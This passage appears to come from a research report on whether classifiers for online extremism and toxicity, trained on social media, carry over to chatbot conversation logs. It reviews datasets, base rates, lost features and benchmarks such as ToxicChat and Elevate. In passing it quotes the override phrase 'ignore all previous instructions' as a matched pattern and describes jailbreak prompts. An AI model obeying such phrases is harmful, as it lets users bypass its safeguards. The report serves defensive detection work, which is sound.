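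Both headline figures are recall, and they come from separate tests. In the terrorism test, the classifier caught about 27 of the 28 terrorist quotations and wrongly flagged about 40 of the other 811 (5 percent). So roughly six in ten flags were false, even though terrorist statements are far more common in this collection than in ordinary life. For the extremism test, the researchers first removed every quotation labelled terrorist, which an operator couldn't do reliably with unlabelled messages. When a single classifier had to choose among all three labels, it got only 47 percent of the extremist quotations right and labelled another 43 percent terrorist.

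The choice of speakers is a bigger problem than the small numbers. British and EU politicians stood in for the general public. The words most typical of the centrist quotations concerned British politics, while those most typical of the terrorist ones referred to the twin towers and other targets, so a classifier could do well by recognising the subject alone. The researchers did include Islamic campaigners against violence, so that talking about Islam would not by itself look suspicious. But the quotations are all public statements by notable people, which are very different from what an ordinary user types. The researchers also describe splitting the data by quotation, not by speaker, so the classifier may have been trained on some of a person's statements and tested on others.

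Only about a quarter of the quotations from people classed as terrorists were themselves labelled terrorist, and 22 percent were labelled centrist. A perfect classifier of statements would therefore miss a terrorist most of the time if it saw only one statement.

Lahnala and colleagues used many posts per person to try to predict which Reddit users would become regulars in communities for incels, or "involuntary celibates". They compared 82 users who later did with 100 general Reddit users. Their model used the 11 trait scores from posts written before joining. It did slightly better than chance eight to ten months ahead, and reached an AUC of about 0.9 three or four months ahead.

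The result is promising but comes from an easy comparison. The comparison users came from Reddit at large, where film and American football were among the most common topics. A fairer test would compare the 82 users with lonely men who complained about dating but never joined an incel community. All 82 went on to post in incel communities in at least 10 of 12 consecutive months, so the sample leaves out people who looked around and left. Joining a forum is also only a proxy for adopting its ideology.

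### Choosing negatives and agreeing on positives

Small, balanced comparisons are common in this field. *Understanding the roots of radicalisation on Twitter*, for instance, reports an F1 of up to 0.9 on 112 pro-ISIS users and 112 general users. Precision is much higher with that even split than it would be on a platform where positives are as rare as Rowe and Saif found them.

Researchers can make the test harder by collecting negatives that contain the same keywords as the positives. *Contextual Semantics for Radicalisation Detection on Twitter* analyses 114,000 tweets containing radicalisation terms, about 17,000 from pro-ISIS users and 97,000 from general users. If a word list flagged them all, only about 15 percent of the flagged tweets would come from pro-ISIS users. Many people use the same terms to report the news, discuss religion or argue against extremists. Including their tweets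 as negatives can force a classifier to learn context. But keyword sampling leaves out tweets that don't contain the terms, so the false-alarm rate in such a collection can't be used as an estimate of the rate across a whole platform.

In *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*, Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023) chose their negative examples more deliberately. They paired text from explicitly white supremacist sources with neutral and anti-racist text from similar places. Anti-racist text provides good counterexamples because it discusses many of the same subjects for the opposite purpose. The researchers found that including it reduced bias, and that their approach as a whole worked better on new kinds of text. The positive labels are still rough, because a post about the weather can be labelled white supremacist if it appears on a white supremacist site.

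Even careful human coders can disagree about what counts as a violent threat. For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) had three people read each of 30,000 posts from Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and an incel forum, looking for violent threats. The coders disagreed on 676 posts, while a majority labelled only 243 as violent. They agreed completely on nearly 98 percent of the posts, mainly because almost all were plainly harmless. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.48. The disputed posts included jokes, hypothetical threats and remarks about "destroying" an opponent in a debate. A classifier trained only on the majority's labels gets no information about how uncertain those labels are.

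Most of the datasets described here concern jihadists, the far right or incels, and *IYKYK* (2025) describes the available datasets of radical content as limited in both ideology and language. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024) introduces COUNTER, a broader dataset than most, with jihadist and far-right material in English, French and Arabic. Its creators also published the annotators' disagreements.

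COUNTER has separate labels for how radical a text is and whether it calls for action. Most of the other datasets don't make that distinction, so their users can easily mistake extremist content for recruitment. A man who posts ISIS slogans may be trying to recruit his readers, or he may be showing off to people who already agree with him. Extremist content is an equally poor sign that someone is about to act. *Online signals of extremist mobilisation*, from the British security research centre CREST, points out that people who intend to act and people who merely support action both post ideological and hateful material. Of the classifiers described here, only Scanlon and Gerber's was built to detect recruitment, which they defined to include attempts to radicalise.

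### Moving between platforms, ideologies and periods

Chen and colleagues also measured directly what happens when a classifier trained on one platform is applied to another. Their task was detecting violent threats, which is related to detecting extremism but narrower. Besides their own posts, they used an older set of YouTube comments that another team had labelled for threats. From each dataset they took all the violent items and an equal number of non-violent ones, for a total of 484 posts and 2,774 YouTube items. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on word counts.

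| Tested on | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy after training on the other dataset | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 82.2% | 72.3% | 9.9 points |
| Reddit, Parler and incel forum | 73.6% | 68.0% | 5.6 points |

Guessing would score 50 percent on these balanced sets, so with the move the classifier lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing on YouTube and about a quarter on the other platforms. The YouTube loss is well outside the margin of error, which Chen and colleagues put at about 2 points. The loss on the other platforms is less certain because the margin there is about 4 points.

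The classifier trained on the other dataset may have done worse on YouTube partly because it had only 484 training posts, against about 2,500 for the one trained on YouTube. But the YouTube-trained classifier also did worse on the other dataset than the one trained there, despite its larger training set, which suggests a real difference between the datasets. They differ in their labels as well as their language. For example, Chen's team did not count a news report of a killing as violent, and they note that the YouTube labels differ on this point.

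The researchers conclude that platforms may not need their own training data, since the signs of violent language are similar enough everywhere. That is too optimistic for anyone who has to act on the flags. Only 0.81 percent of the full set of 30,000 posts were violent. At that rate, if a classifier with 73.6 percent accuracy made errors equally often on violent and non-violent posts, about 2 percent of its flags would be correct, even on the platform it was trained on. The study does show that some of the signal carries over to other platforms. Newer models might lose less in the transfer than word counts do, but a chatbot log differs from a YouTube comment in more ways than a Parler post does.

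Pooling the two datasets didn't help much either. A classifier trained and tested on both together scored 81.0 percent, almost the same as the average of the two original scores weighted by each dataset's share of the pooled items, which is 80.9 percent. YouTube supplied 85 percent of those items.

How well a classifier works on an ideology it wasn't trained on is harder to assess, because these studies rarely hold one ideology back for testing. Lahnala and colleagues describe their method as generalising strongly across different kinds of text, but they derived their 11 traits from all their communities at once. In their results, ISIS magazines scored relatively high on dogmatism and state control, white supremacists on nationalism and social dominance, and incels on coldness and moral detachment. A classifier trained on ISIS material might therefore rely on traits that are faint in incels'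 posts and perform poorly on them. One of the 11 traits, "national self-interest", appeared in 60 percent of posts on general Reddit and 38 percent on the white supremacist forum.

Garrido Veliz and colleagues come closer to testing whether small models trained on one subject work on another, although they first retrained the models on neo-fascist posts. The model originally trained to detect homophobia reached 80 percent accuracy. One originally trained to detect hate speech in general reached 77 percent, the same as the general-purpose language model RoBERTa, so earlier training on hateful text did not always help.

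Classifiers can get worse over time even when the platform and the ideology stay the same. In *Pathways to Radicalisation*, Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025) argue that classifiers quickly go out of date because extremist communities change their language so fast, and that most methods suit one community at one moment. Their position paper doesn't measure this decline. The month-by-month tests by Ferrara and colleagues give some idea of it, although their features mostly describe behaviour, not language. With all six months combined, their random forest had an AUC of 0.87 and caught 89 percent of the suspended accounts. When they trained it only on January and tested it on February to June, the AUC fell only slightly, to 0.84, and precision rose to 98 percent, but it caught just 68 percent of the suspended accounts.

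The January model had less training data, so age may not explain the whole drop. The results also did not worsen steadily with distance in time, since a model trained on January to April caught 96 percent of the accounts in May and June. The January result is consistent with a badly placed threshold, because the model still ranked accounts almost as well as before. A lower threshold might have caught many of the accounts it missed.

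## Which signals survive the move to a chatbot log

When a social-media classifier is applied to chatbot logs, some of its inputs are missing and others no longer mean the same thing. Ferrara and colleagues found tweet, hashtag and retweet counts the most useful, but only the tweet count has a rough equivalent in a chatbot log, which is the number of messages the user sends.

None of the studies below tested an extremism classifier on chatbot logs. They cover customer service, abuse of chatbots, toxic language and writing style, so any conclusions about extremism are inferences. The replacements proposed in the last column of the table still need testing.

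| Feature family | What it measured on social media | What is left in a chatbot log | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ties | Who follows, mentions or retweets the account | Nothing | Several accounts using the same extremist persona or pasting the same appeal, which only the company could see |
| Audience reaction | Likes, shares and replies from other people | One reply, always from the model | Whether the model challenges, echoes or escalates the framing |
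| Sharing | How much of the account's output repeats other people's posts | Pasted text, often without a source | What the user asks the model to do with the pasted text |
| Timing | Posts per day and gaps between posts | Gaps that depend partly on how long the model's replies take to read | Changes from the user's own past pattern across sessions |
| Profile | Follower counts, username, links | Very little in a transcript | The persona the user chose and any saved instructions |
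| Topic words | Subjects and slang typical of extremist posts | Most of the words, but less sign of whose views they express | The words, plus who wrote them and what the user wants done with them |
| Emotion words | How much anger or hatred a post expresses | Probably much of the anger | Anger in the user's own words, and its target |
| Group language | "We", "brothers", "our people" | Possibly less from the user, but some in text the model drafts | Who "we" includes and who it excludes |
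| Sentence embeddings | Similarity to extremist posts or questionnaire statements | Similarity of subject, blurred by instructions and pasted text | Embeddings of only the claims that users make as their own |

### Ties, reactions and timing

Chatbot logs have no follower or retweet counts. If someone fills those columns with zeros, a random forest trained on Twitter accounts will still produce a score, but the score will be that of a Twitter account that has no followers and never shares anything. Retraining the classifier without those features is safer, but it requires access to the original training data.

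Chatbot logs still contain timestamps, so it is easy to miss that the gaps between messages measure something different. On Twitter, the gap between two posts reflects when the user chose to post. A chatbot answers almost at once, so the gap between two user turns in a session mostly reflects how long the person took to read the reply and type the next message. Thirty messages in an hour could come from someone obsessed with a topic or someone trying to fix a spreadsheet. Gaps between sessions are more informative because the user still decides when to come back.

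The best comparison for those gaps is probably the user's own history. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analysed six months of conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed their habits very little. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Someone who suddenly starts talking to a chatbot for three hours every night will therefore stand out more clearly against their own past than against the average user.

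The study measured features such as sentence length, subject and type of task, so it doesn't show that people's beliefs are equally stable. A sudden change might also come from a new job or a new baby. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that researchers often use, over-represents experienced users and contains many near-identical prompts that look automated. It also identifies people only by scrambled internet addresses, so it is a poor source for learning what normal timing looks like.

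### Writing to a model and writing to a person

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human service agents with messages sent to chatbots. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness, 5.3 percent for grammar and 1.4 percent for variety of vocabulary. Clarity, informativeness and emotional intensity did not differ significantly. The result for emotion is mildly encouraging because it suggests that users don't hide their anger from a chatbot, but customers' anger about refunds is weak evidence of how people express anger about a minority.

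They also tested how this shift affects a classifier. They trained a language model to recognise what customers wanted, using 13,000 opening messages from chats between people, then tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They compared this baseline with three alternatives that used rewritten training messages, and a fourth that kept the baseline classifier but rewrote the incoming messages.

| What changed | Accuracy relative to the baseline |
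|---|---|
| Trained only on terse, blunt rewrites | −2.6% |
| Trained only on formal, elaborate rewrites | −1.8% |
| Trained on the originals and both kinds of rewrite | +2.9% |
| Baseline classifier, with incoming messages rewritten to resemble messages to people | −1.9% |

The terse rewrites were meant to imitate how people write to chatbots, but training on them alone made the classifier worse. Zhang and Yu conclude that variety in the training data matters more than a close match in style. That is plausible, but the mixed set also contained about three times as many examples, which could explain some of the gain. The 2.9 percent relative gain is also small. For example, it would raise a baseline accuracy of 80 percent to about 82 percent.

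For confidentiality, Zhang and Yu published only relative changes. They also don't report how the baseline did on new messages between people, so the study can't show how much the move to chatbots reduced accuracy. Their results do give a reason to distrust the shortcut of having a language model rewrite user turns as forum posts before classifying them. Rewriting lowered accuracy even on simple service requests, and it could easily remove the sarcasm or coded term that made an extremist message recognisable.

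Other studies broadly agree that people are blunter with models. Participants in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) worked on tasks with both a chatbot and a person, and one reported being "not as afraid of being more direct" with the chatbot. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that on companion services, terse words such as "ok", "bro" and "wtf" were typical of users, while the chatbots wrote in warm, flowery language. A classifier that associates abrasive language with extremism could therefore flag many people who are blunt only because they are talking to a chatbot.

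Users' style also changes within a conversation. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, found that after the first turn, users wrote shorter, simpler prompts and said "you" more often. They suggest that users treat the model as a machine at first and then more like a person. Another possible explanation is that follow-up questions are naturally short. Either way, the same user can give a classifier different stylistic signals at turn one and turn five.

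A related problem is that the model picks up the user's vocabulary. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely than usual one party is to use a word just after the other has used it. For common nouns in English WildChat conversations, the increase was 44 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users. In two collections of conversations between people, it was 10 to 13 points. Users therefore copied the model about as much as people copy each other, while the model copied users far more. The data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently.

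Rowe and Saif could treat the spread of pro-ISIS terms between connected Twitter users as a possible sign of influence. In a chatbot log, a term used by both the user and the model may only show that the model copied the user. If a user writes "the great replacement" once and the model repeats it five times, the log contains the phrase six times. Counting the user's words separately and recording who used a term first would avoid that inflation.

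### Words without a clear owner

Social-media classifiers learn mostly from posts in which people state opinions. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which draws on 1.5 million conversations, reports that 49 percent of messages ask for information or advice, 40 percent ask the model to produce something, and only 11 percent mainly express something. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests for information or advice are still the largest category outside work. These figures cover every subject, and conversations about politics may contain more opinion. The way a request frames its subject can also reflect a point of view.

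Users also paste in a lot of other people's writing. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that two-thirds of writing tasks involve changing text the user supplied. In the 1,319 long GPT-4o conversations studied in Chen, Guan and Jeong's *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026), the median user turn was only 18 tokens (words or parts of words), but a few huge pasted prompts raised the average to 324. Posts in the incel communities that Lahnala and colleagues studied averaged 109 words. A classifier built for posts of that length would often have too little text to work with in a chatbot log, and would sometimes have several pages that the user didn't write.

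The clearest evidence of how the move to a chatbot log affects word features comes from Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*. They searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for word patterns that might show hostility towards the model. A language model then judged samples of the matches, counting a match as correct only if the user was being hostile or coercive in their own voice. Quotation, fiction, role-play, code and translation counted as errors.

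| Word pattern | Correct matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to override the model's rules | 61 of 74 | 82.4% |
| Threats | 36 of 73 | 49.3% |
| Insults | 21 of 70 | 30.0% |
| Identity-based hate | 1 of 76 | 1.3% |

Phrases like "ignore all previous instructions" did well because typing them is usually an attempt to override the rules, but a slur can appear in a translation, a film script or a question about its meaning. If the same holds for extremism, a request such as "make this recruitment post friendlier" should transfer better than a list of hateful words. But the 1.3 percent does not estimate how precise an extremism word list would be, because the researchers were looking for abuse of the model, and people who use chatbots to attack minorities have little reason to insult the chatbot.

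Zeng and colleagues also tried a simple rule to avoid counting matches in pasted text. In messages longer than 800 characters, most patterns counted only if they appeared in the first 400 or last 200 characters, where users tend to put their instructions. The rule removed 21 to 25 percent of the matches for profanity, insults, threats and sexual coercion. It would miss a threat that a user wrote in the middle of a long message.

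More sophisticated classifiers make similar mistakes. Schneider and colleagues read 500 conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had scored as toxic, and disagreed with the tool on 8 percent of them. One user asked how to select the "children" of an element on a web page, then wrote "how can I remove these children?" Another pasted in insults and asked the model to rate their toxicity. An extremism classifier that reads one message at a time could make the same errors.

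### Who "we" refers to

On an extremist forum, "we" often means the movement and "brothers" means its members. No such group is present in a chatbot conversation, so users may say these words less often. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared how often the same people say "we" on forums and to models. Chen, Guan and Jeong looked only at change during a conversation. Users' rates of "I" and "you" moved slightly towards the model's, but their rate of "we" did not. Users also said "I" less as conversations went on, as strangers did in telephone calls, so a fall in "I" is poor evidence that a group identity is replacing someone's personal one.

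When group language appears in a user turn, it may not mean what it does on social media. A user may simply call a companion chatbot "bro". "We" might mean a nation, a family, or the user and the model. A classifier would need the surrounding turns to distinguish these uses.

By default, models seem to use very little group language. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compared replies that caregivers received from people in online communities with replies from models told to sound like peers. Words such as "we" and "our" made up about 8 in every 1,000 words of the human replies but 0.3 in every 1,000 from the GPT model. All three models tested used "you" about twice as often as the people did. If the pattern holds for other subjects, a model turn that uses "we" on behalf of a political cause would be unusual enough to deserve attention.

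Counting uses of "we" can't separate a "we" that sets a group against an enemy from the one in "we can fix this formula together". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a language-model judge a rubric that ignores a collaborative "we" and flags one that implies the model is human. A version for extremism could check whether the model places itself and the user in a group that has an enemy. The original rubric also ignores cases where the user asked for a human persona. The new version would have to drop that exemption, because it needs to catch a recruiter persona no matter who requested it.

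### Grok in public threads

Grok, xAI's chatbot, falls between a forum member and a private chatbot because it replies publicly when users on X tag it. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads containing 1,098,394 posts from March to October 2025 for *@GROKSET*. Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments, so the dataset is closer to this report's subject than most chatbot data.

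Public threads show who replied to whom, which private logs don't. Migliarini and colleagues used these replies to map ties between participants, and found that in most threads people had few ties to one another. The tightly connected groups usually had fewer than 20 people. Grok complicates any such map because it links everyone who questions it, so a neo-Nazi and a fact-checker can appear two steps apart. Anyone reusing network features should probably remove Grok from the map first.

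Audience reactions also survive, but they may mean something different for a chatbot. Within the same thread, Grok's posts received 37.5 percent fewer replies and 8.3 percent fewer likes than people's posts, excluding the opening post. The researchers take this as a sign that users don't treat Grok as a social equal. Another possible explanation is that a factual answer often ends the discussion. In either case, a classifier that learned from human accounts to treat few replies as a sign of little influence could underestimate the effect of Grok's posts.

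The researchers then ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity detector, on Grok's replies. It flagged 366 of them, or 0.09 percent. Three people read all 366 to see what had prompted each reply, and two patterns stood out.

In *persona adoption*, the user tells the model to play a character, and the model follows the character's style where it would normally hold back. One user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy for flood victims in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words added. Grok did so, and the message remained sympathetic. In *tone mirroring*, the model picks up the user's manner without being told to. Another user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok explained the science in equally coarse language.

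Neither reply promotes hatred, which shows how easily a toxicity score can reflect style rather than content. A request for an extremist character could have a similar effect, and the character's opinions would then matter more than the swearing. Keywords can also mislead. When a user asked how a cartoon heroine would handle "jewish subversion", Grok played along with the story but said the phrase didn't belong in it. A keyword search would match both the user's question and Grok's objection.

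Detoxify found no threats or identity attacks in Grok's replies. Grok may have produced none, or almost none, but the method would have missed some kinds. The software considered specific categories only when a reply scored above 0.90 for general toxicity. It then checked the categories in order and kept the first match. Obscenity came before threats and identity attacks, so an obscene threat could have been counted only as obscenity. Threats and identity attacks also needed a score of 0.9, while obscenity needed only 0.6.

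The three readers would probably have noticed an open threat among the 366, so the bigger uncertainty is what the roughly 400,000 replies that Detoxify didn't flag contain. A calm statement that some minority should lose the right to vote might score low because it contains no swearing. The researchers acknowledge that X may also have removed the worst replies before they could collect them.

Planting known threats among the replies would show how many the detector catches. People could also read a random sample of the unflagged replies, but the sample would have to be large. Even if they read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That rate would mean about 400 harmful replies across the whole dataset, more than the detector flagged in total.

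### One grievance, written two ways

Suppose a man posts this on a forum: "Brothers, the council has given another forty flats to outsiders while our own families wait. The papers won't print a word about it. How much longer are we going to take this? We meet on Thursday at the usual place. Bring someone new."

Suppose he takes the same grievance to a chatbot and types, "write a short speech for thursday. council gave forty flats to outsiders, local families still waiting, papers wont print it. make people want to do something". Both texts are invented.

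| Feature | Forum post | Chatbot request |
|---|---|---|
| Network ties | His followers and the people he usually replies to | None |
| Audience reaction | Members may agree, object or promise to come | The model writes a speech or declines |
| Timing | The gap since his last post, and any burst of activity before Thursday | The gap since his last session, if the classifier can see it |
| Topic words | Council, forty, flats, outsiders, families, papers, print, Thursday | The same eight |
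| Spelling | "Won't" | "Wont", which a simple word count treats as a different word |
| Group language | "Brothers", and "we" or "our" three times in 43 words | None in 26 words |
| Invitation | "Bring someone new" | None |
| Sentence embedding | Probably close to other posts that rally a group | Probably close to other housing complaints, and to other requests for speeches |

A classifier that had learned only topic words might score the forum post and the chatbot request about equally. One that had learned to recognise recruitment would probably score the request much lower, because it lacks the post's greeting, "we" and invitation. These may reappear in the model's reply. A speech that opens "Neighbours, how much longer are we going to wait?" uses the same kind of group language as the forum post, but the model wrote it for the man to read aloud to others.

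Neither text proves that he is an extremist. The meeting could belong to a tenants' association, in which case both texts should be labelled "grievance". If other posts or earlier turns show that it belongs to an extremist group, the forum post is an attempt at recruitment and the request is recruitment drafting. If someone pastes the forum post into a chatbot and asks for a summary, all the post's word features reappear in the chat, but that person could be the housing officer who has to answer it.

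## Testing the transfer on chatbot conversations

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a social-media extremism classifier on labelled chatbot logs. Two recent projects come close. *Beyond the pale* (2026) describes a search for extremist text in language models' training data. A manual check suggested that about half the documents extracted by the first two stages of the search contained extremist narratives or hate speech, but those documents aren't chats. *XGUARD* (2025) grades the extremist content that models produce, so it tests the models rather than a classifier. One of its recruitment examples begins "Brothers, rise up!", which sounds much more like a forum post than a chatbot request.

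The best measurements of how much performance a classifier loses when it is moved from social media to chatbot conversations come from toxicity detection, where the main study dates from 2023. Repeating that study for extremism would require suitable conversations, and each of the four main kinds is incomplete in some way.

| Test data | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Real users in large numbers | Long conversations, stored memory and any check on what users believed |
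| Donated logs | Real users, sometimes over a long period | People who would never hand over their chats |
| Analyst-written conversations | An ideology and a stage chosen in advance | A user who reacts freely to the replies |
| Simulated users | Conversations that adapt to the replies, at low cost | A person whose beliefs can change |

### Real logs

The best-known public collections are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which holds a million conversations from 2023. Users sent an average of 1.9 messages per conversation in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zeng and colleagues searched for hostility towards the model, and WildChat conversations average two to three turns. A conversation that short can contain a threat or a request for a recruitment post, but it can hardly show someone's beliefs hardening.

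Many of the people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, and some came to see what they could make a model say. The mix of users also differed greatly between models. OpenAI's moderation tool marked user messages as harassment or hate in 0.54 percent of conversations with an early Claude model, but in 7.21 percent of those with a small open model called FastChat-T5. Most of the variation appeared in users' first messages, before the model had replied. If testers took their positives mainly from one model's logs and their negatives from another's, a classifier could score well by telling the two groups of users apart.

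Repeated text can also inflate a classifier's test score. Among the messages that matched Zeng and colleagues' hostile word patterns, 37.4 percent were exact copies of an earlier match. Attempts to override a model's rules produced 6,403 matches but only 2,199 distinct texts, because people paste the same templates. If copies of one template are in both the training data and the test data, the classifier can score well on them through memorisation. Testers should remove the copies before they divide the data.

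Extremist conversations are so rare that testers may use an existing filter to find them, but they also need to read messages the filter did not flag. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to train a moderation model, drawing harmful and harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat according to labels from OpenAI's moderation tool. That is a reasonable way to collect training examples, but a test set built like this would leave out whatever the filter misses, which may be what a new classifier needs to catch. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 user messages that neither of their two detectors had flagged, and found four that should have been. The sample is too small to give a useful rate (the 95 percent interval runs from 5.5 to 30.6 percent).

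Donated logs, such as those in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), can follow one person for longer. But someone planning an attack or recruiting for a banned group is unlikely to donate their logs.

### Written and simulated conversations

Dukić and colleagues designed test prompts around phases of radicalisation and ideological domains. Prompts like these make it easy to compare results across ideologies, because testers know what each conversation is supposed to represent. However, they depend on an analyst's idea of how a radicalising person sounds. An analyst who has spent years reading extremist forums may well use the vocabulary of those forums. The classifier learned from the same vocabulary, so the test will then overstate its performance.

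Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched an expert-written benchmark at the United Nations in July. It consists of single prompts requesting help with attacks, so it could be used to test a detector of operational requests but not one that looks for changes in belief over a conversation.

Simulated users are language models that play the person's side of the conversation. The simulator in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has objectives for certain turns and adapts its messages to the chatbot's replies. The researchers used the same simulator and instructions for every chatbot they tested, so any difference in the outcome would come from the chatbot. Five of their own experts rated the realism of the simulated behaviour from 1 to 10 without knowing which model was involved.

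A more thorough check comes from mental health research. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used 810 conversations, three for each combination of five vulnerabilities, six intents and nine chatbots. Twenty-seven doctors then rated a sample of 375 user messages and the chatbots' replies. The sample covered all ten levels of an automated judge's safety score, so the doctors saw exchanges the judge had passed as well as ones it had failed. A test of an extremism classifier should also sample across the full range of scores, because reviewing only flagged messages can measure precision but not recall.

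*DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 simulated exchanges about suicide and self-harm, reports that clinicians' safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. Turns about extremism may be no easier to label, since "they'll get what's coming" could be a threat or a remark about an election. Testers would need to measure how often coders agree on each label before scoring a classifier against it. Even purpose-built conversations also tend to be short. In *DistressBench*, 416 of the 419 multi-turn tasks have exactly three user turns.

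If the positives come from a simulator and the negatives from real logs, a classifier can separate them by recognising machine-written text, a problem that matters less when testing a chatbot. The novelists, moderators and angry tenants used as negatives should therefore come from the same simulator as the extremists. A safety-trained model may also write extremists who are milder than real ones, making them unrealistically hard to detect, or fall back on clichés that make them unrealistically easy to detect.

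The replies may also be unrealistic. Researchers usually collect them through an API, which lets programs exchange messages, rather than through the website or app that ordinary people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found large differences between the two. These differences hardly affect a classifier that reads only the user turns in a scripted conversation, but they could change the results for one that reads the replies.

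### The Elevate benchmark

Elevate, a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square, is the closest thing to a ready-made test set for this subject. Two of its developers, Windeler and Rice, explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that earlier benchmarks rarely involved long conversations and focused more on the deliberate production of extremist content than on how people radicalise.

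Elevate's developers first write scenarios, which are prompts like those a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send. They base these on open-source intelligence, and a panel checks them for accuracy. The panel includes practitioners who work directly with people leaving violent extremism. A simulated user then talks to the chatbot, and judges score each whole conversation against a rubric. Windeler and Rice planned to compare human judges with AI judges, but treat the experts' evaluations as authoritative.

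Mackenzie Rice describes the two types of scenario in an interview with Jankowicz (2026), *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. In *exploration* scenarios, the user is mainly looking for information, and the chatbot is tested on whether it notices a risk that should lead it to refuse or withhold part of its answer. In *expression* scenarios, the user brings a grievance, and the chatbot is tested on whether it avoids escalating it. To give invented examples, asking how an attacker justified his choice of victims would be exploration, and writing that nobody will listen until somebody gets hurt would be expression.

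The team tested 11 chatbots. It had developed the criteria in workshops with governments, civil society groups, researchers and platforms, keeping the three areas where they agreed most. The baseline criterion is avoiding ideological escalation, which a chatbot can breach by endorsing extremist ideas or by introducing them. Because one criterion covers both, coders would have to re-examine the failures to distinguish chatbots that echoed a user's ideas from those that escalated them.

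A chatbot fails a scenario when a majority of the expert judges fail it. Rice says the team didn't require unanimity because people disagree about what counts as harm in conversations that are still far from attack planning. This is a sensible way to reach a verdict, but it hides the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one. The individual votes would be more useful for testing a classifier, because being uncertain about a conversation that divided the judges isn't the same mistake as being uncertain about one they all failed.

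A bigger obstacle to using Elevate as it stands is that its verdicts apply to the chatbot's behaviour, while most source classifiers assess the person who wrote the text. If a simulated user announces an attack and the chatbot responds perfectly, the chatbot passes, but a classifier of user turns should flag the conversation, so someone would have to label the user turns separately. The scenarios are also meant to resemble messages from vulnerable people, so a tester would have to add messages from students, journalists and others who might be mistaken for them before measuring false alarms. The exploration scenarios should help with this measurement, since curiosity about an attack isn't endorsement of it. Windeler and Rice invite researchers who want to use the dataset to contact them.

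### ToxicChat

*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) first tested whether classifiers trained on social media transfer to chatbot conversations. It covers toxicity, which only partly overlaps with extremism, since a polite recruitment message may not be toxic and an angry complaint about software may be.

The dataset contains 10,166 prompts, randomly sampled from messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. It includes only the first message of each conversation. Of all prompts, 7.1 percent are toxic. A separate label marks the 1.75 percent that are jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, often inside harmless-looking text.

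Four of the researchers labelled the prompts. To save work, they first ran the prompts through Perspective, Google's tool for scoring the toxicity of online comments, and counted any that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading them. A trial suggested that this shortcut would miss one toxic prompt in 48.

They then ran four existing detectors without retraining them. Two were commercial tools, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, which they used at the recommended thresholds. The other two were HateBERT, a language model that its developers had retrained on text from abusive Reddit communities, and ToxDectRoberta, a toxicity detector.

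| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Share of jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% | 11.6% | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% | 34.6% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, 2023 | 11.7% | 84.3% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 2.7% | 90.9% | 5.3% | 1.2% |

In a sample of 1,000 prompts, 71 of them toxic, Perspective would catch about two of the toxic prompts and OpenAI's tool about eight. HateBERT would catch 55, but it would flag around 870 prompts in total. The prompts it flagged were slightly less likely to be toxic than a prompt picked at random, so flagging every prompt would have given higher precision and perfect recall.

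The detectors failed in opposite directions, so it is hard to predict what an extremism classifier would do. It might raise few flags and miss nearly everything it should catch, or it might flag almost every user. The first failure is easier to overlook because an operator who reviews only the flags would find nine in ten of them correct.

A badly placed threshold may explain part of Perspective's poor recall. Lin and colleagues found no threshold at which the commercial tools separated toxic from non-toxic prompts well, but prompts with higher scores were generally more likely to be toxic. A lower threshold would probably have caught more toxic prompts and raised more false alarms.

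These figures don't measure a drop in performance, since the researchers didn't run the same detectors on social-media posts labelled by the same people. Their second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the training data. They trained versions of the same base model, RoBERTa, on several older toxicity datasets and on half of their own, then tested every version on the other half. They repeated this five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

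| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of jailbreaks caught |
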